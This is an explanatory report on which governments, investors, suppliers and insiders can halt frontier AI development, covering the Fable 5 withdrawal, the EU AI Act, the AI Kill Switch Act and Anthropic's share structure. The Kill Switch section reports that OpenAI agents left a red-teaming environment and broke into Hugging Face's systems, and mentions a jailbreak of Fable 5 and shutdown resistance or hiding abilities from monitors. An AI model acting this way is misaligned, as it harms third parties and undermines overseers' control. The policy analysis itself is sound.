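The episode is good evidence that the US government can order a withdrawal and that a large developer will obey within hours. It is weaker evidence that such a halt would last, because Anthropic lost the use of its newest product for less than three weeks while its rivals kept selling theirs, and both sides were working to end the halt almost from the start.

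### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still off the market, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, beginning with partners that the government had vetted. OpenAI withheld the broad release only briefly, and the Guardian, which Perez cites, reported the wider release on 9 July.

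The voluntary agreements to which Perez attributes the delay began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI had made similar arrangements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the original agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after their public release. They did not require anyone to publish the test results.

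OpenAI had agreed to let officials test a model but not to wait until they were satisfied, so it was probably free to refuse. But it had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best model off the market with a letter, which gave it good reason to treat a request as an order. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how much a request could achieve on its own. A request might achieve much less after a year in which the government had issued no directives.

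The request also had opponents close to the President. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models departed from the strategy of winning a global race. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote. Such objections could threaten a longer halt, because the President could end one as easily as his officials had begun it.

### Executive Order 14,409 and control over early access

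Ten days before the directive, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

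For those models, the agencies must design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public launch.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Preclearance would require a developer to get official approval before releasing a model, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. Under the framework, a developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

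This limit covers only the powers created in that section. Another provision preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so the order did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls. The order also gave no legal basis for the directive and names no one who may halt a model already on sale. The US government's published policy was therefore voluntary review when it forced a withdrawal using a power it had not published.

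The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary system could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out or if the agencies defined covered models too narrowly. It also suggested that 30 days might be too short to find some risks. Still, the Fable 5 directive gave developers a strong reason to take part, since early testing might help them avoid a recall.

Officials may have gone beyond the order. In April, before the order existed, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to an earlier Mythos model to about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 17 July CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would decide which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Quartz (2026) summarised the report as saying that developers would need Washington's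 approval before they brought partners into a launch.

CNBC relied on unnamed sources. The White House insisted that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can be legally free to refuse and still expect trouble if it does. If CNBC's sources are right, the White House has turned the order's joint choice of partners into a veto. It could then delay a model's early release by approving nobody, but it would have no obvious way to stop the developer from using the model internally.

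### What the European Commission can do

European Union law defines officials' powers much more clearly. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties against any developer that offers such models in the EU, wherever it is based.

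The Commission would normally begin by asking the developer for documents and information, and it may first open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. For the evaluation, it can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

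The Commission can then require the developer to meet its legal duties. If the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold another dialogue, and if the developer offers commitments to deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. It could then enforce a promise that began as voluntary, whereas Anthropic's promises to Washington seem to have no outside enforcer.

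Under the Act, the Commission "requests" these measures, but a developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of 40 billion euros could be fined up to 1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information. The developer has a right to be heard before any fine is imposed, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

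It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers. Perez, writing two months after they took effect, opens with two recent cases in which someone stopped an AI system, neither of which relied on a law written for AI. A public order to withdraw a leading model would have been hard to miss, but an information request or an evaluation could stay confidential for months, so the lack of news is weaker evidence that the Commission hasn't used those.

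In spring 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The company closed ChatGPT to Italian users for about four weeks, while people elsewhere kept using it. The European Commission oversees a much larger market, but it too can only decide what developers offer inside that market. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision made in Washington.

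The European procedure has a clear legal basis and lets the developer respond before it has to act. But it could take months, whereas the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. A system that developed a dangerous new ability might cause harm before the Commission had finished consulting.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Most AI laws around the world offer even less than the European procedure. Perez surveyed forty instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how several parties should coordinate a halt, what evidence they must preserve and when the system may run again. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI services. The EU requires a "stop" button or something similar for systems it classes as high-risk, but does not specify who must press it or what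 happens if nobody does. Perez finds that US state laws on AI mostly require reports, assessments or disclosures instead of giving officials the power to halt a system.

The count gives a detailed European regulation and a short set of guidelines equal weight, so seven out of forty is a poor measure of how much legal power exists. It is better evidence that lawmakers have rarely thought through how stopping would work in practice.

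Perez's study of harmful incidents is closer to practice. It found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. He began with about 1,400 reported incidents and kept 1,213. Two language models from different developers coded them independently, following rules he had fixed in advance. They also coded whether somebody could have stopped the systems that kept running.

Fixing the rules beforehand makes it harder for a researcher to adjust the coding until it supports his theory, and using models from two developers reduces the chance that one model's quirks explain the result. But two language models can misread a report in the same way, since developers train them on much of the same text. The coding also requires a judgement about events that never happened, namely whether someone could have stopped a system. And a news report may leave out that a company quietly switched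 something off.

A larger problem is that incidents enter the collection because harm occurred, while a system stopped in time usually leaves no incident to report. The 80 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how often people fail to stop dangerous systems. It also covers all kinds of AI harm, many far from the frontier, so we cannot infer from it how likely a government is to stop a leading model. Still, it suggests that nobody should expect a halt by default.

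### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before Congress would give the US government the kind of statutory power Anthropic said it would accept. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the sponsors also cited the Fable 5 directive.

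Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. The requirement would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that sell access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

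The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First she or he would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down,
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage,
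- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from those monitoring it, and
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The developer would have to obey while it appealed. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. It could also appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The department would check compliance through audits, data from the system or on-site inspections. A developer that defied an order would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model might prefer to pay, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene.

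This would fill several of the gaps that Perez identifies. The law would specify who decides, what evidence is needed and how to appeal, and inspectors could check whether the developer had stopped. But the bill might not have applied to either of the events its sponsors cited.

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning exercises in which testers deliberately provoke a model to misbehave. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover it. The bill arguably would, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on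 that phrase.

The Amazon researchers' jailbreak also fits the bill's criteria poorly. They got Fable 5 to find software flaws, but there is no sign that the model resisted a shutdown, hid anything or caused damage on the scale required. The Commerce Department would probably still have needed export controls to withdraw the model. Limiting a statute to incidents that have already occurred gives developers more protection, but it leaves officials without a clear power to act on a danger they foresee.

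Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyberattack. The Hugging Face case supports him, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Thierer also fears that developers would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, but almost any safety standard carries that risk. With the Fable 5 directive, however, officials have already stopped a model without a dedicated law. If the bill fails, they may well do so again, with less explanation and weaker grounds for appeal than under the bill.

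Republican Senator John Kennedy's rival proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would give control of the switch to the companies that own the models. He has warned against putting "any government" in charge of it, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. His approach could ensure that a developer can stop its model, but it would not help if the developer didn't want to. In September Kennedy tried to advance his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

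On 26 November the Lieu and Moran bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it. He will then be in a stronger position, because Democrats take control of the House in January and House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

### Why these powers barely touch training

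Governments can already keep a model from customers, at least for a few weeks. The White House delayed GPT-5.6 by asking, and the Commerce Department removed Fable 5 by directive. The European Commission can legally delay or remove a model inside the EU, if it is willing to follow its procedure and defend the decision in court. These measures work only if the developer runs the model on computers it controls or rents.

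Withdrawing a model from sale doesn't stop the developer from building the next one. The June directive, as Anthropic described it, did not order the company to stop training, and Anthropic trained its new classifier while Fable 5 was off sale. A withdrawal might even help training a little by freeing chips that had been serving customers. The developer does lose revenue, which could slow its research over many months, but Fable 5 was off sale for only nineteen days, too short a time to test this.

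Export controls could affect training more directly. The June directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A directive that barred such staff from an unfinished model could disrupt any laboratory that employs many of them, though American citizens could continue working on it. No government is known to have used export controls this way, and a developer would have strong reasons to challenge the attempt in court.

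The EU's AI Act gives officials some warning of a large training run. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after they learn that it will. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could learn that a developer was training a dangerous model and have no clear power to stop the training.

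The American bill would not change this much either. It applies to companies that offer a system to others, and Lieu has said it would not prevent development. Even the lawmakers who most want a power to shut models down do not want to use it on training. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in October Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, both supported a kill switch but rejected slowing AI development. "China's not going to stop," Guthrie said.

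## What hold do investors, cloud companies and chip makers have on the labs?

Training requires money and chips, so the companies that supply them might seem better placed than governments to stop it. They have four kinds of hold on a developer: votes, the next round of funding, the supply of computing power, and contracts that require fixed payments. The fullest published record of how these work is Anthropic's prospectus, the financial disclosure a company must make before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026, amended it in November and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

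### Votes

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can order or rule out a halt, so an investor with most of the votes could do either. But Anthropic's largest corporate backers have almost no votes. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of the company at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in April consisted of non-voting stock and convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary votes, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

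Anthropic's public shareholders can vote, but the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. Outside investors therefore can't order or prevent a halt by voting, and they would struggle to do either by suing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors who paused training for safety reasons would therefore have a good defence.

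### The next round of money

A developer that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and investors can refuse or attach conditions. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not adopted a more conventional structure by the end of the year. SoftBank did not have a majority stake, but it still tied funding to a change in how the lab was governed. OpenAI completed the change that October, though it also had other reasons to do so.

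Anthropic's backers have attached revenue conditions to their financing. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom, which produces Google's specialised AI chips, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's lease payments in convertible notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but if Anthropic misses the agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and the notes may convert into shares at a 15 per cent discount to the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. None of the reported terms forbids a pause, but a pause that cut sales far enough would trigger these revenue provisions even if everyone agreed that safety required it.

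Investors' leverage depends on how badly the developer needs their money, and at the moment Anthropic doesn't need it badly. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had most of that in September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Investors who bought its shares in November can't take their money back from the company. They can sell to someone else, which may lower the share price and make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money or pay its staff in shares. Investors can therefore make a halt more expensive, but to force one they would all have to stop providing new money at once and then wait for the company to run out.

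### The supply of computing power

A cloud company could stop a developer's training within minutes by switching off the chips it runs on, whether or not it had a legal right to. No other private party comes as close to having the power to order a halt. But Anthropic could move its most important work elsewhere, because it uses Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips as a single pool. The cloud company would also lose income and risk a lawsuit for breach of contract.

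SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, may be able to stop supplying Anthropic more easily than other suppliers can. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed agreements with SpaceX for computing power worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic can leave the deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract to supply Anthropic that either side can end with the same notice, so it may be the SpaceX deal. If so, Elon Musk could take away a large block of a competitor's chips without proving that it had done anything wrong. That would slow Anthropic, though it would still have its other suppliers.

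Suppliers already ration capacity for commercial reasons. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to sell it everything it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). Anthropic went to other suppliers and paid more. It is also leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres run by partners, to depend less on competitors over time.

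A shortage of computing capacity could also slow training without anyone intending a halt. Some suppliers borrow to buy chips and build data centres. *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, by Shetti and Basil, quotes a warning from Anthropic that if lenders pull back, these suppliers may deliver capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all. Chip makers, further up the supply chain, could slow many developers at once, but whether they do is mainly a question about states, because most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan.

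However, no supplier can prevent a developer from halting. A cloud company can insist on payment, but it can't make the developer train anything on the chips.

### Debt and fixed payments

Anthropic owes little in ordinary debt, only $6.2 billion in convertible notes to Amazon, but it has committed to spend far more on computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that, in the version of the prospectus filed on 2 November, the company committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Google's capacity, it would still owe Google the other $41.3 billion. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract has a similar clause, and Anthropic can also cancel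 capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

Other payments go to companies that exist mainly to own chips. Under a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment will have to be sold, and if it sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if $10 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. A ratings analyst quoted by Fortune thought Google's chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them.

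Broadcom and the banks thus have a strong interest in Anthropic's income, but they cannot object to a pause as long as Anthropic makes its payments. If it defaulted, creditors could go to court and perhaps force it into bankruptcy, where they would press for whatever recovered the most money. They would probably want the models to stay on sale, and might want to sell them to another developer, so a company that paused until it went bankrupt could lose control over whether the pause continued.

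### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic reported purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It expects to pay $69.8 billion of this in the year after 30 September 2026 and to spend $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The rest runs to 2045.

Some of this may never fall due. About $213.8 billion belongs to agreements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The cloud company Lambda failed to secure a site by an agreed deadline, so either side may now cancel a $34.9 billion contract. Anthropic said it had no current plan to cancel, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. But the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements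 without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

Newspapers published much lower totals before the amendment, because they worked from earlier drafts and counted different contracts. In September Reuters reported a total of at least $518 billion (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). The six contracts described in the article add up to almost exactly that: $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft, $161.2 billion in Broadcom leases, up to $84.5 billion with xAI and about $20 billion with AMD. The first four make up the 80 per cent that Reuters called non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

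The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's cloud agreements at about $450 billion. Asianet Newsable includes the Broadcom leases in that figure, but the contracts it lists total nearly $500 billion. The leases are more likely additional to the $450 billion, which would explain why the same article also gives a total of over $600 billion. The $447.5 billion that Anthropic expects to spend by the end of 2030 is a separate measure, though it also rounds to $450 billion.

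After Anthropic's public IPO filing in October, MarketWatch and the New York Times each put its computing commitments at up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that MarketWatch had combined firm commitments with spending that might not happen.

### Could Anthropic afford a pause?

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. It then held an offering of about 980 million shares at $83 each, worth $81.3 billion. Existing holders sold about 23.6 million of those shares, which leaves roughly $79.4 billion for the company before fees. A separate sale to technology companies added $26 billion. The cash and the company's proceeds from both sales total $237.2 billion, about 3.4 times the $69.8 billion due in the first year.

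This comparison is too simple to show how long a pause could last, because it leaves out the later, larger payments. If Anthropic spreads the rest of its spending evenly to the end of 2030, it will owe about $116 billion a year from October 2027. It also has to pay staff and other running costs. Its costs apart from computing were about $7.7 billion in the third quarter, including $2 billion in non-cash charges, so a reasonable estimate of the cash it needs for them is $23 billion a year.

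The comparison also leaves out sales, which continue during a training pause. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualized. The table gives rough estimates for a pause that began on 30 September 2026, assuming the money from November's share sales was already in hand.

| Sales during the pause | Money left after one year | When the money would run out |
|---|---|---|
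| None | $144 billion | Autumn 2028 |
| Half the third-quarter pace | $178 billion | Mid-2029 |
| The full third-quarter pace | $212 billion | Autumn 2030 |

The dates could easily be wrong by many months. Anthropic could make the money last longer by cancelling the contracts it is free to leave, or by paying Broadcom in notes. But it could also lose funding that depends on revenue, and it has to pay taxes on employees' shares out of the proceeds. Payments will probably rise over the period instead of staying level, which would leave more money in the early years. None of this comes close to using up the cash within a year.

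A short training pause might even improve Anthropic's cash position. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has, and during a pause it could serve them with some of the chips it now uses for training. It might also rent less computing power at short notice. Such rentals cost it $5 billion in the third quarter and helped turn an operating profit into a loss, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

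A developer risks losing customers once rivals have better models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, though he also mentions seasonal effects. One quarter is weak evidence, but if he is right, sales respond within months to which company has the best model.

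Competitive position therefore limits a pause of up to a year far more than cash does. Over several years, the two limits merge. Anthropic has signed contracts that will cost about 1.7 times its current yearly sales, so it has to grow to pay for them, and it told investors that its success depends on continuing to develop the most capable models. Rosenbacke and colleagues' claim that capital will prevent the labs from slowing down therefore seems wrong for a six-month pause but close to right for a four-year one, unless rivals also stop or suppliers agree to renegotiate.

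### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Anthropic's planned $26 billion share sale shows how closely the roles of investor, cloud company and chip maker overlap. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron, though some reports omit Micron. They agreed to buy Class N shares if the public listing went ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). The prospectus did not state how much each company would buy, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO*.

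Critics call such deals circular financing, because the developer spends much of the money on its investors' products. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy at least $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft (covered in tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*). By November 2026 that minimum had grown to $47.2 billion. These investments make a supplier's sales look more secure than they are, because the supplier partly paid for them.

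Owning part of a developer also makes a supplier's threat to cut it off harder to believe. If Amazon refused to serve Anthropic, it would risk a contract worth at least $110 billion and a stake worth about as much. Schelling's argument about large threats applies especially strongly to such a supplier.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have conflicting interests in a pause. They sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and build competing models, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes. Anthropic warned investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. If Anthropic alone paused, Google might win some of Anthropic's customers but lose on its investment in the company. Google's long-term contract and large stake probably give it more reason to want Anthropic to grow than to stop, but that may change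 if Claude takes too much business from Google's own models.

### OpenAI and the labs with parent companies

OpenAI relies on partners in a similar way. It expects to share the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion plan for data centres, with SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in late 2025. At that time, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's computing business first, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers.

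In September 2025, the chip maker Nvidia gave OpenAI another reason to keep building when it announced that it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. OpenAI would not have received the later investments if it had stopped expanding. The agreement was only a letter of intent, so neither company could count on it.

OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027 and has not published a prospectus, so outsiders can't make the same estimate for it as for Anthropic. OpenAI may be less able than Anthropic to withstand a long pause if its commitments are larger relative to its cash, but this is a guess without the terms of its contracts.

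Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in both would lose less if the two labs slowed down together than if only one did, because customers who left one might go to the other. But non-voting shares give the investor no way to require a joint slowdown, and competition authorities might object if it tried.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs do not need outside investors, because their parent companies make large profits from advertising. Each parent company decides how much money and computing power its labs get, so it can order a halt or refuse to allow one. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's control, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing.

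xAI also depends on its parent, SpaceX, which raised about $86 billion when it listed its own shares in June 2026. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic shows a further way to pay for a pause: an AI company can rent out chips it is not using. If xAI paused, SpaceX could lease more of its computing power and recover some of the cost. The tenant might well be another developer that used the chips to train its own models, in which case the pause would slow xAI and speed up a competitor.

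### Gulf funds and other state investors

Sovereign wealth funds invest government money, so they can have goals that private investors do not. MGX and Singapore's state-owned Temasek invested in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. GIC (2026), another Singaporean state investor, helped lead the round. These funds were among more than twenty large investors, and nothing suggests that any of them can order Anthropic to stop or continue.

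Besides money, a Gulf government can provide land, electricity and permits for data centres, and it may want chips or AI services in return. In a July 2025 memo to Anthropic staff, which later leaked, Amodei wrote that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company and make their requests harder to refuse. He also wrote that Anthropic would find it hard to stay at the frontier without such money.

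That influence probably weakened once Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from the public. The Gulf states also depend on American export licences for advanced chips. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that helped to found MGX, has considered taking on American owners to protect its access to chips, according to a brief item published alongside The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A Gulf fund that pressed an American lab against the wishes of the US government would put those licences at risk.

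A state investor might be more willing than a private one to lose money for a political aim. In principle, it could support a halt that private shareholders would resist, or refuse to fund a lab that paused. No Gulf fund has publicly done either.

### Has an investor or supplier ever demanded or blocked a safety measure?

There seems to be no public case of an investor or supplier making its money or chips conditional on a pause or a safety test. Much of this bargaining is private, so such a demand could have gone unreported. But Anthropic's financing is now unusually well documented, and the conditions reporters found in it concern revenue, leases and the installation of equipment.

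Google's refusal to give DeepMind a separate structure was close to blocking a safety measure, but the dispute was about control, and the founders did not ask to stop any particular system. Microsoft bypassed a safety measure in 2022, when it tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed this in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it.

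In June 2026 a Commerce Department directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had prompted the directive by finding a way around the model's safeguards. Nothing published so far suggests that Amazon asked for the model to be withdrawn or threatened to cut off Anthropic's chips, though it had more than enough leverage to make its concerns heard in private.

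## Who inside a company can order a stop, and who can overrule them?

A chief executive can usually stop a release or a training run by instructing the engineers who run the computers, because they work for her. Whether the stop lasts depends on the directors, who can dismiss her. At the frontier developers, outside shareholders have little say in choosing the directors.

| Developer | Chief executive | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who elects those people |
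|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Seven directors | A trust elects four, and the founders can decide the other three |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Directors of OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Directors of Alphabet, its parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's directors | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX's directors | Musk |

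### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares, three of which carry votes but no right to profits.

- Class A shares are the ones the public can buy. Each has one vote, but together they never have more than 49.9 per cent of the ordinary vote.
- Class N shares have the same financial rights but almost no votes. They belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, and generally become Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them.
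- Class F is a single share with 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own.
- Class T is also a single share. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors.
- Class E shares go to employees other than the founders, who can vote them only on certain limited matters.

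Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can normally decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and Amodei can't decide alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A voters. For example, if one founder left and the other six divided evenly, the public shareholders might briefly decide the outcome.

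Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' majority by issuing more shares, and the arrangement has no fixed end date. It starts to end once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the company then takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

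Anthropic added founder control late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no founder share and left control with the Trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholders.

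These votes matter less for a halt than one might expect from the 50.1 per cent figure. They decide who fills the three board seats that the Trust does not control, and whether ordinary shareholder proposals pass. The board and the executives it supervises have the authority to order a pause.

### Could the Trust make Anthropic stop?

If the trustees wanted to stop a training run and Amodei refused, they could not order the halt themselves, because the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They could not dismiss him either (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, who could outvote the other three and order the halt or replace Amodei as chief executive. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect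 others.

The founders would need the employees' help to overrule the Trust. In thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the two groups together can do so. The employees' power comes from their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares each employee has pledged to charity. Because the Trust's main power is to choose directors, overruling it would presumably mean changing or removing that power. A halt the board had already ordered would stand until the directors changed their minds or somebody replaced them.

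When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Some observers feared that Amazon and Google might use this provision to remove the Trust if it cost them money. The new rules seem to give people inside the company the decisive role instead. Employees who have pledged a lot to charity may well care about Anthropic's mission, but they also work for the founders, and their gifts are worth more when the share price rises.

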